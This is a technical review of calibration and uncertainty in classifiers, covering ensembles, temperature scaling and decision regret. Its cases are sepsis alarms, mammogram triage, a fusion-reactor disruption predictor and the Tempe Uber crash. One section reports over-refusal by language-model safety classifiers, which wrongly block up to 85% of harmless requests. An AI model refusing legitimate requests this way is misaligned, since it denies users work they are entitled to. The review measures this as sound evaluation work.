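| Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Calibrated? | Accuracy on the images it keeps |
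|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 50% | yes | 50% |
| 0.8 for half, 0.2 for the rest | 80% and 20% | yes | 80% |
| 0.9 for half, 0.7 for the rest | 80% and 20% | no | 80% |

The miscalibrated version in the last row is as useful for deferral as the calibrated one above it if there are labelled cases for choosing the cut-off. Without labels, a user who wanted 80% accuracy might keep every image because the stated confidences average 0.8, but the actual accuracy would be 50%.

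Calibration can also conflict with caution when data are scarce. Suppose *s* of *N* patients with the same readings were in danger, and a hospital estimates the risk as (*s* + α)/(*N* + 2α). Grefsrud and colleagues show that this estimate is generally right on average only if α is 0. But if the only patient on record was in danger, setting α to 0 gives the next patient with those readings a risk of 1, while setting it to 1, which treats all risks as equally plausible beforehand, gives 2/3. Grefsrud and colleagues want estimates to be calibrated where data are plentiful and to move towards 0.5 where data are scarce.

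### Measuring calibration

Most tests report the expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by the classifier's confidence in its chosen label, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. For example, a network might classify 100 images, with 90% confidence on 60 of them and 60% confidence on the other 40. If it is right on 70% of the first group and 60% of the second, the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

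The measured calibration error depends on how researchers choose the bins, and Simeone notes that no choice removes the sampling noise while keeping enough detail to show where the errors are. The measure also hides errors that matter for rare hazards. Suppose a monitor gives every patient a risk of 0.001 when the true rate is 0.01. Its confidence in "harmless" is 0.999 and its accuracy is 0.99, so its calibration error is only 0.009. With an alarm threshold of 0.005, however, the monitor would raise no alarm for these patients, even though their true rate is above the threshold.

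The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each category's probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Both poor calibration and poor discrimination make it worse, which is why the base-rate forecaster has a mediocre Brier score despite having no calibration error.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the cheap correction that averaging has to beat. It divides all of a trained network's scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the *T* that makes the known outcomes of some held-out cases most probable. For a yes/no alarm, this means

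corrected log-odds = log-odds / *T*

A temperature above 1 lowers a network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For example, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a probability of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) becomes about 0.91. The correction requires no retraining and adds almost no computation to a prediction.

Temperature scaling never changes which side of 0.5 a yes/no probability is on, or which of two patients has the higher predicted risk. It can change an alarm at any other threshold, but moving the threshold would have the same effect. With a temperature of 2, an alarm threshold of 0.20 on the corrected probability is equivalent to one of 0.059 on the uncorrected probability. Averaging networks can also change which patient has the higher predicted risk, because it shrinks some patients' log-odds more than others'.

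### Calibration on altered inputs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known comparison of the two approaches. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on copies of the test photos altered in 16 ways, including blur and noise, at five strengths each. They fitted the temperature on unaltered photos, as a developer would have to before installing a system. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error across the altered test sets.

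| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

For the median CIFAR-10 set, temperature scaling alone gave 87% of the ensemble's improvement over the single network. At the lower quartile, it was better calibrated than the ensemble (0.022 against 0.031). It worked less well when the photos were harder to recognise, because a constant chosen on clear photos corrects too little for blurred ones. On ImageNet, it gave less than half of the ensemble's improvement even at the median.

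Most of the ensemble's gains came from the first five networks. The results for dropout were less consistent. On ImageNet, dropout was better calibrated than the single network, but its probabilities were slightly worse overall, as measured by the median Brier score (0.754 against 0.733).

Averaging did less well on the one large yes/no task, which used 37 million records from the advertising company Criteo. The networks predicted an outcome that was positive in about 25% of cases. To imitate change over time, the researchers replaced some of the input values with random ones. At the median level of change, the calibration error was 0.097 for the single network, 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.100 for the ensemble. But the ensemble had the best Brier score, 0.366, against 0.385 for the single network and 0.391 with temperature scaling.

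Always predicting the base rate would have scored about 0.38 on that task. The single network did no better than this, and the ensemble did only slightly better. Temperature scaling made the results worse, possibly because the network had been slightly underconfident on familiar records, so the correction made its probabilities more extreme.

Even the best method could make wrong predictions with high confidence. In a test with DNA from ten known and 60 unknown groups of bacteria, less than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

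### One larger network instead of several

An ensemble has more parameters than one of its members, so its advantage could come from size instead of averaging. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in each layer of the single CIFAR-10 network. The wider network was no more accurate and no better calibrated on moderately or heavily altered photos. However, it had only about four times as many weights as the original network, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many.

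In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared the two more thoroughly. They tested over 200 trained image classifiers of many designs, along with ensembles of four, on familiar images and on unfamiliar or altered images of the same categories. Single networks that scored better on familiar images clearly tended to score better on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles followed the same trend for accuracy and the Brier score, so their gains on unfamiliar images were no larger than their scores on familiar images would predict. On unfamiliar images, ensembles were also no better calibrated than single networks that matched their calibration on familiar images.

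In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks and a single wider network had the same Brier scores, 0.084 on familiar photos and 0.210 on a newer collection gathered in the same way. They also tended to improve on a single small network on the same photos, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar photos and 0.76 on the newer ones.

Abe and colleagues also examined the spread of the members' predictions. An ensemble's Brier score is always lower than the average score of its members, and the difference is the variance of their predictions. For patient B, whose five models range from 0.05 to 0.60, averaging lowers the squared error by 0.043 whether or not the patient dies. The spread therefore shows how much averaging helps compared with picking one model at random.

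Disagreement among ensemble members was less useful for recognising unfamiliar images. Members disagreed more about these images, but each member was also less certain about them. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain, the amount of disagreement was nearly the same. They advise caution about using disagreement to separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty.

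Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, and training one large network to match an ensemble can be difficult. Their evidence also covers only neural networks for images. But a developer who can run five networks should also test a single network that uses as much computation as all five, preferably with temperature scaling.

### When the average does worse

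Ensembles only roughly approximate the Bayesian average, and a more exact calculation can be much less accurate than a single network on degraded images. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) calculated the average with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples networks in proportion to how plausible they are given the data. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photos, this average beat a single network's accuracy by more than 5%. On the most heavily pixelated photos, it was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%.

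The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The corner pixels are black in every training image, and the network receives black as 0. Each weight attached to a corner pixel is multiplied by 0, so its value doesn't affect how well the network fits the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the fit to the data, so the posterior for that weight is the same as its prior, and each sampled network gets a random value for it.

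The random weights on corner pixels do no harm until an image has noise in its corners. They then pass the noise into the network, and averaging does not cancel it out. Suppose a ReLU unit would otherwise receive 0, a corner pixel has the value 1, and its weight follows N(0,1). The unit outputs a positive number in half of the sampled networks and 0 in the other half, so its average output rises from 0 to 0.40. Ordinary training penalises large weights, so it pushes a weight that never helps towards 0, and noise in the corners has little effect on the single network.

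The same problem arises whenever a weighted sum of the inputs is constant in training. Suppose a monitor has two thermometers that always gave the same reading in the training records. The data then determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which stays as random as it was under the prior. If one thermometer fails, that random difference affects the prediction.

Noise was especially harmful in the tests because it breaks such regularities. Rotating or shifting the digits mostly preserved them, and the Bayesian average stayed competitive. With fog added to the digits, one version of the average did no better than guessing, while an ensemble was over 90% accurate. Ensembles avoid the problem because ordinary training shrinks each member's unused weights.

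Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that removes most of this randomness. For the first layer's weights it is

N(0, αΣ + ε*I*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, *I* is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In directions where the training inputs vary, the weights can vary too. In directions where the inputs never change, the variance is only ε, so the weights stay close to 0. With this prior the Bayesian average became competitive with ensembles, particularly on photos from a different collection. It still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 photos with altered contrast, and for one type of network on digits the prior alone made little difference.

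The method is too slow for large networks, so the evidence comes from small ones. The faster approximations that developers use, including dropout, often perform better on altered inputs, partly because they stay close to an ordinarily trained network.

### Small training sets

Averaging should help most when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this for detecting unfamiliar images. They trained networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 handwritten digits, then tested them on a mix of new digits and pictures of clothing, alphabets and other symbols. The Bayesian version averaged 500 sampled networks. Both versions flagged an image as unfamiliar when their probabilities were spread across many categories.

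The table shows the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over four kinds of unfamiliar image.

| Training images | Single network | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 93% | 46% |
| 1,000 digits | 74% | 30% |
| 5,000 digits | 65% | 17% |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 photos | 34% | 33% |

The gain almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, where both versions started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Flagging photos by the spread between sampled networks worked worse there than using the single network, and wrongly flagged 50% of familiar photos. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simple prior they used for the photos.

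Part of the gain on digits could come from better training. With 500 digits, the Bayesian network classified 92.6% of familiar images correctly and the single network 84.2%, perhaps because the researchers had tuned the Bayesian network's prior. They did not test an ensemble, which might have achieved some of the same gain with much less computation than 500 samples.

Izmailov and colleagues found that the Bayesian average can be less accurate than a single network when training data are very scarce, because more combinations of inputs then happen to be constant across the training set. The approximation methods probably explain much of the difference. Raina and Schmah gave each weight its own normal distribution and learned its centre and width in training, which is much less exact than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

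### The cost of wrong probabilities

None of these four comparisons assigned costs to false alarms and misses. Izmailov et al. measured accuracy, and Raina and Schmah mainly measured detection. Ovadia et al. and Abe et al. measured accuracy, calibration and overall scores such as the Brier score. For yes/no outcomes, the Brier score reflects the average cost to users whose cost-loss ratios are evenly spread, but only the advertising test had such outcomes.

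In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) measure decision loss directly. They define regret as the extra loss from acting on a classifier's probabilities instead of the true ones, and split it into two parts. Calibration regret is the part that recalibration can remove. Grouping regret is the remainder, which arises because the classifier gives the same probability to cases with different risks.

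If the classifier outputs *p*, the hazard's actual frequency at that output is *c*, and the correct threshold is *t*, then

calibration regret = (C_FA + C_miss) × |*c* − *t*|

when *p* and *c* are on opposite sides of the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 4, so the threshold is 0.20. If the monitor outputs 0.30 for a group whose true frequency is 0.10, it sounds an alarm that costs 0.90 on average when silence would cost 0.40. The regret is 0.50, which equals 5 × 0.10. If the true frequency is 0.22, the monitor is still miscalibrated, but the alarm is the right choice and the regret is 0. A large calibration error can therefore be harmless, and a small one near the threshold can affect many decisions.

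Grouping regret depends on how risks vary within a group. Each group in this table has a calibrated probability of 0.30, so the monitor sounds the alarm for everyone, with an average loss of 0.70.

| True risks in the group | Variance | Lowest possible cost | Grouping regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| half 0.25, half 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | 0 |
| half 0.05, half 0.55 | 0.0625 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| 70% at 0, 30% at 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 |

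The alarm is right for everyone in the first group, but half the patients in the second should not have triggered it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on this regret for a given variance. With these costs and a calibrated probability of 0.30, the regret is at least 5 × (variance − 0.07). For the last group, this lower limit equals the full regret of 0.70.

Temperature scaling can't reduce grouping regret. *Beyond calibration* (2022) proves that any reversible recalibration leaves the variation within groups unchanged, since patients who shared a probability still share one afterwards. Averaging over models can separate them, because patients with the same plug-in probability can have different averaged probabilities. Whether this lowers the expected loss depends on whether the new grouping matches the true risks.

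Perez-Lebel and colleagues used their limits to decide when a model needs more than recalibration. On language tasks, the limits identified cases where further training (fine-tuning) improved decisions. They also found that multicalibration, which corrects probabilities within many overlapping subgroups, needs less computation than fine-tuning and reduced regret more than ordinary recalibration. They did not compare single networks with averaged ones, but the same estimates would show how much of the loss an ensemble could remove at most.

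### Classifiers that screen language-model requests

Companies use classifiers to block harmful requests to language models and harmful answers from them. A false alarm blocks a legitimate user, and a miss lets harmful content through. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose language models and dedicated safety classifiers, called guards, on seven collections of about 200 items each. About half of the items were harmful. Each model chose between flagging an item and letting it pass, and Hu calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

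The last column below shows each model's total penalty for 50 harmless and 50 harmful items, calculated from its error rates with a false alarm counted as 1 and a miss as 4.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 60 |
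| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 113 |

OLMo is the best calibrated of these models, but its decisions lead to the highest loss. Flagging everything would give a loss of 50, which is lower than the loss from using OLMo, Qwen or Llama. These are all small, older models, and the ranking would change with the penalty for a miss.

Fitting one temperature per model reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any labels. Llama still flagged 85% of harmless items. It was right on only 54% of items. A high enough temperature could therefore make its confidence match its accuracy but leave it little more useful than the base-rate forecaster. Correcting a bias towards flagging requires adding a constant to the log-odds or moving the threshold. A version of Llama trained to reason before answering had a false-alarm rate of 17%, but its miss rate rose to 21%.

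Harmful requests make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of these collections. If 1% of requests were harmful and Gemma's error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

Confidence was still useful for choosing which decisions a person should check. For every model, setting aside the least confident decisions lowered the error rate on the rest, though some models improved far more than others. The guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, but several missed more of the harmful content they were not designed to cover.

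A reviewer who sees only doubtful cases will not catch confident mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore counts the errors that guards make with more than 90% confidence. Two highly accurate guards, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, were less well calibrated than a new guard, LLaDA-Guard, whose average calibration error was 0.0875. LLaDA-Guard scores a text under each possible label instead of predicting the label directly. Like the other two, it is a single model, so its lower calibration error did not come from averaging over several models.

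## Results in hospitals, fusion reactors and vehicles

Benchmarks test classifiers on stored images and texts, where false alarms have no practical consequences. Studies of real alarm systems come closer to showing whether handling uncertainty better improves alarms, but they are harder to interpret because developers usually change several parts of a system at once.

### A sepsis alarm that can decline to answer

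COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next 4 to 48 hours. Its developers, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, trained it on records from UC San Diego Health and tested it there and at Emory University Hospital. It uses 40 variables, such as heart rate, laboratory results and age, and has three modules:

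1. The first module gives old measurements less weight, then compresses all the inputs into a shorter list of numbers. The weight of a measurement taken δ hours ago is 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−α²δ/24))), where the network learns a separate α for each variable. If α is 1, a new reading has a weight of 1, a day-old reading 0.54 and a three-day-old reading 0.09. The average value of each variable is set to zero, so an old reading fades towards the average.
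2. The second module compares the patient's list with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it finds the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If that share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no score.
3. For all other hours, the third module turns the list into a risk score between 0 and 1. The alarm sounds if the score passes a threshold.

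The second module uses a form of conformal prediction to filter out unfamiliar patients rather than to output a set of possible outcomes. COMPOSER doesn't average over models or measure their spread. The developers chose the stored examples partly by how many measurements were missing and how badly the network had misjudged them, so the filter may also reject patients like those the network misjudged.

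### False alarms at a second hospital

At Emory, Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network that had the same number of inputs. The table shows the results for 45,812 intensive-care patients.

| | Plain network | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.296 | 0.043 |
| False-alarm rate | 33.0% | 9.3% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.910 | 0.925 |
| Alarm precision | 23.0% | 24.3% |

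In a unit with 20 beds, the plain network would cause about six false alarms an hour and COMPOSER fewer than one.

Oddly, precision hardly changed when false alarms fell by 85%. The researchers probably calculated precision and the false-alarm count on different bases. If both described the same hours, the plain network would have raised 0.088 true alarms per patient-hour (0.296 × 0.230/0.770), but only about 3% of the hours were septic, so that rate can't have exceeded about 0.03.

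With a base rate of 3% and a false-alarm rate of 33%, the plain network's precision could not exceed 8.6% even if it detected every septic hour. The same calculation gives COMPOSER a precision of about 21%, so an hour it flagged was probably more than twice as likely to be septic as one flagged by the plain network.

COMPOSER's reported precision of 24.3% is close to the value calculated from its other figures without the indeterminate hours. Its reported detection rate of 78.9% may also exclude those hours. If so, counting indeterminate septic hours as misses would lower the detection rate to about 68%.

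In the three intensive-care groups, COMPOSER set aside 12–14% of septic hours and 25–28% of non-septic hours. In the emergency departments, it set aside 7–10% of septic hours and 14–16% of non-septic hours. In the median group, it set aside all the septic hours of only 1.1% of septic patients, who therefore had no chance of a warning.

The comparison does not isolate the filter's effect, because the plain network lacked both the filter and the first module. The filter set aside 28% of hours. If those hours were no more prone to false alarms than the rest, removing them would have reduced the plain network's false alarms only from 0.296 to about 0.21 per patient-hour. The filter could explain the whole reduction only if more than nine in ten of those hours would otherwise have caused a false alarm. Running COMPOSER with the filter switched off would have shown how much the filter contributed.

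The alarm threshold may explain part of the gap. The researchers chose thresholds that caught 80% of septic hours in the San Diego training data, then used them unchanged at Emory. A network with normally distributed scores and an area under the curve of 0.910 can catch 80% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of about 15%. The plain network's rate was 33%, so its threshold was probably too low for Emory's patients. This comparison is rough because the researchers used a different counting rule to calculate the area. Resetting the threshold might have removed many of the false alarms without setting any patients aside.

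Some of COMPOSER's false alarms may still have been useful. About half were for patients who had another serious problem within 72 hours, such as a suspected infection or a need for mechanical ventilation, or who developed sepsis after the 48-hour limit.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat a patient labelled indeterminate differently from one with a low score. They suggest ordering more laboratory tests in some of these cases. If staff do nothing, the label only silences the alarm, and the system misses any sepsis in those hours.

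### Deaths before and after the alert

UC San Diego Health later introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where it alerted the nurse when it predicted sepsis. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared the 705 days before the alert with the 145 days after it, covering 6,217 patients with sepsis. The share of patients who died in hospital was 1.9 percentage points lower than their statistical model predicted it would have been without the alert (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. The share who received the full recommended package of sepsis care rose by 5.0 percentage points.

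The emergency-services news site EMS1 reports that the fall in mortality amounts to 22 lives saved, and that deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

In a before-and-after comparison, other changes can look like effects of the alert. For example, the 145 days ran from December 2022 to April 2023, so they included no summer or autumn. Boussina and colleagues adjusted for differences between the periods, but the result still depends on how well their model predicted what would have happened without the alert.

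Even if the alert did save lives, the study can't show that the indeterminate label helped. That would require comparing departments that used COMPOSER with the label and departments that used it without the label. The reduction in deaths could come entirely from nurses receiving earlier warnings about patients with high scores.

### Sending borderline patients to a language model

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version, COMPOSER-LLM, which gives borderline patients a second check. The alarm sounds if COMPOSER's score is at least 0.75 and stays silent if the score is below 0.5. For scores in between, a language model reads the patient's clinical notes, which COMPOSER does not use, and looks for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A separate calculation then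 ranks the possible diagnoses. The alarm sounds if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection.

The researchers compared this system with COMPOSER alone at its usual threshold of 0.6, and with a simpler version in which the language model helped assess only the likelihood of sepsis. They used records of 1,746 emergency visits, then ran the system live for six weeks on 754 more.

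| | Detection rate | Alarm precision | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Past records** | | | |
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| With sepsis check | 72.1% | 31.9% | 0.021 |
| With ranked diagnoses | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| **Live use** | | | |
| COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| With sepsis check | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
| With ranked diagnoses | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

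In the past records, the ranked diagnoses reduced false alarms per true alarm from 3.4 to 0.9, with almost no loss of detection. This comparison is more informative than the one at Emory because all three systems started from the same COMPOSER scores. Both versions with a language model also sent the same range of scores for a second check, so the difference between them comes from how they handled those borderline patients.

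Like a blood test, the notes can help even when all plausible models agree. COMPOSER-LLM treats a case as uncertain when a single score is close to the threshold, and does not use the spread of the models' predictions. The language model was not a good substitute for COMPOSER. When it judged sepsis from the notes alone, it caught only 34.4% of cases, with a precision of 35.1%.

The live test confirmed the accuracy figures but did not measure whether patients did better. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm sounded. Many of these patients may have needed a doctor's attention even though they did not meet the definition of sepsis.

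UC San Diego later ran a randomised trial in two emergency departments. In the trial, language models measured the quality of care for severe sepsis and gave staff quick feedback (UC San Diego Health, 2026). This is a different use of AI, so the trial cannot show whether deferring uncertain cases improves an alarm.

### Mammograms that the AI reads alone

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so there is already a reliable fallback for uncertain cases. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study in which an AI system gave a probability of cancer and a measure of uncertainty for each examination. If the uncertainty was low, the AI decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

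Researchers led by Sarah Verboom applied this strategy to 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht. They chose the limits using data from half of the women and tested them on data from the other half.

| | Two radiologists | AI and radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |
| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |

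The uncertainty measure identified the cases that the AI handled well. The area under the ROC curve was 0.96 for examinations with certain predictions and 0.87 for those with uncertain predictions.

The researchers tried several measures of uncertainty and chose the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region of the breast. For a yes/no outcome with an averaged probability *m*, entropy is

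−*m* log₂ *m* − (1 − *m*) log₂(1 − *m*)

The entropy is 0 when *m* is 0 or 1, and peaks at 1 when *m* is 0.5. Two women with the same average have the same entropy, however much the underlying predictions disagree, so the measure that worked best did not use the spread separately.

A limit on entropy works much like Chow's rule, since cases with a middling probability go to a person. But probabilities of 0.13 and 0.87 have the same entropy, so using one limit for both makes sense only if a missed cancer is as bad as a needless recall. In the test, the strategy missed one cancer that the radiologists had found. The AI's prediction for that case had an entropy of 0.57, which corresponds to an average cancer probability of about 0.13 if the AI leaned towards "normal". A stricter limit for sending women home than for recalling them might have caught this cancer, but radiologists would have had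 to read more mammograms.

The study shows that the AI could have taken over many past readings without an obvious loss of accuracy, but it cannot show how radiologists would perform if they saw only the difficult cases. The test half also contained only about 140 detected cancers, too few to rule out a small fall in detection.

Thresholds chosen on past examinations may not suit new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from British screening services, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. A hospital that let AI decide cases alone would need to check for such changes first.

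### Silencing uncertain alarms in a fusion reactor

A disruption predictor for KSTAR, a South Korean fusion reactor, provides a more direct test of the spread. KSTAR is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines extremely hot gas, called plasma, with magnetic fields. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly becomes unstable and releases its energy, which can damage the walls. The predictor must warn at least 40 milliseconds before the plasma's heat escapes.

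*Enhancing Disruption Prediction through Bayesian Neural Network in KSTAR* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 301 runs of the KSTAR fusion reactor. The network has a probability distribution over the weights in its final part. It samples those weights repeatedly to produce an average probability of disruption and estimates of data and model uncertainty.

The researchers first triggered the alarm whenever the averaged probability reached 0.5, then tried a higher threshold, and finally combined a threshold with an upper limit on one kind of uncertainty. The last two columns of the table show their results as errors per 100 disruptions.

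| Alarm when | Precision | Detection rate | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability is at least 0.50 | 81.9% | 87.8% | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| probability is at least 0.75 | 96.0% | 83.0% | 3.5 | 17.0 |
| probability is at least 0.55 and data uncertainty at most 0.193 | 95.6% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 16.6 |
| probability is at least 0.65 and model uncertainty at most 0.001 | 95.8% | 85.3% | 3.7 | 14.7 |

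Raising the probability threshold accounts for nearly all the reduction in false alarms. Adding a limit on data uncertainty has almost the same effect as raising the threshold. When the sampled models agree, data uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is below the limit of 0.193 only if the probability *p* is above 0.74 or below 0.26. If an alarm also requires *p* to be at least 0.55, then *p* must be above 0.74, which is almost the same as a threshold of 0.75.

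The limit on model uncertainty does use extra information, and it catches 2.3 more disruptions in every 100 than the threshold of 0.75, with about the same number of false alarms. However, Kim and colleagues chose the limits using the same test data on which they reported the results. The best rule with two limits can't score lower on those data than the best rule with one, even if the spread is useless, because the second limit can be set too loose to have any effect. The test set also contained only about 60 runs, so the small advantage could disappear on new ones.

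The researchers chose the limits that gave the highest F1 score, which combines precision and detection but doesn't consider how harmful each type of error is. The model-uncertainty rule gives 15.7 fewer false alarms but 2.5 more misses than the original threshold of 0.50. This is an improvement only if a miss is less than about six times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the original threshold is the best of the four options. A miss may well be that much worse in a large reactor, since Kim and colleagues warn that existing wall materials could not withstand the heat from a disruption.

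All four rules use the averaged probability, so the study doesn't show whether averaging works better than a single network. The spread also covers only the uncertainty in the network's final part. In the study's example of a false alarm, model uncertainty was 0.0016 and data uncertainty was 0.2474. Allowing the rest of the network to vary might have revealed more disagreement.

### Passing probabilities through a driving system

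A self-driving car usually has perception software that identifies nearby objects, prediction software that estimates where they will go, and decision software that chooses how to steer and brake. McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) argue in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each component should pass its probabilities to the next. If it passes only a label, the later components use a doubtful guess as if it were certain.

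They illustrate this with an imaginary junction. An oncoming car is about to turn across the self-driving car's path, but the perception software fails to recognise that its indicator is flashing. With some made-up numbers, suppose the software puts the probability of a flashing indicator at 0.3. A car turns 90% of the time if its indicator is flashing and 5% of the time if it isn't. The most probable label is "not flashing", so a system that passes only labels puts the probability of a turn at 0.05. A system that passes probabilities calculates

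0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

If the car should slow down whenever the probability of a turn exceeds 0.10, only the system that passes probabilities will do so.

McAllister and colleagues did not test either system, so the example doesn't show how often this would matter on the road. The calculation also works with a single network's probability, if that probability is reasonably accurate. They recommend Bayesian networks for every component so that the car can also recognise unfamiliar situations. But they acknowledge that the available approximations may understate uncertainty, and that it can be hard to tell whether a system needs better uncertainty estimates or a better model.

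### Changing labels in the Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much a driving system can depend on the labels it assigns to objects. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct how its software had classified her.

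| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown object | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
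| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Every time the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along a lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually does. It never recognised that she was walking across the road, although it had detected her more than five seconds before the impact.

A probability for each label could have prevented this, because the software could have kept following one object while its probabilities changed. After the crash, Uber chose a simpler solution and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Probabilities alone might not have been enough, because the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

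Uber had also added a one-second pause before any emergency response, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, but it neither braked nor alerted the human operator. The pause began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left. The software then sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because its design did not allow hard braking when a collision was unavoidable. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

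Uber's software paused to gather more evidence only when avoiding a collision already required harder braking than its normal limits allowed, which was when the least time was left. At the software's maximum braking force, the car could not have stopped within 1.2 seconds, but braking that hard immediately would have slowed it to about 18 miles per hour before it hit the woman.

The NTSB's findings do not show that a predictive distribution would have saved the woman. Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic braking system, which was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

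Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The revision included many changes, so the claim does not isolate the effect of any one. The NTSB also lists failures outside the software, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. The operator in the car was looking away from the road for most of the final six seconds.

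### When a robot car should ask for help

In a later experiment, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) compared several ways for a small radio-controlled car to decide when it needs help (*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*). They trained networks on recordings from the car in one building, then tested them on 29,138 short recordings from another. The networks used the camera image and planned steering to predict how soon the car would crash.

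The ordinary, or deterministic, network requested help if its predicted time to a crash, minus a fixed safety margin, was less than two seconds. The Bayesian networks made many predictions for each image and requested help if

average predicted time − β × standard deviation < 2 seconds

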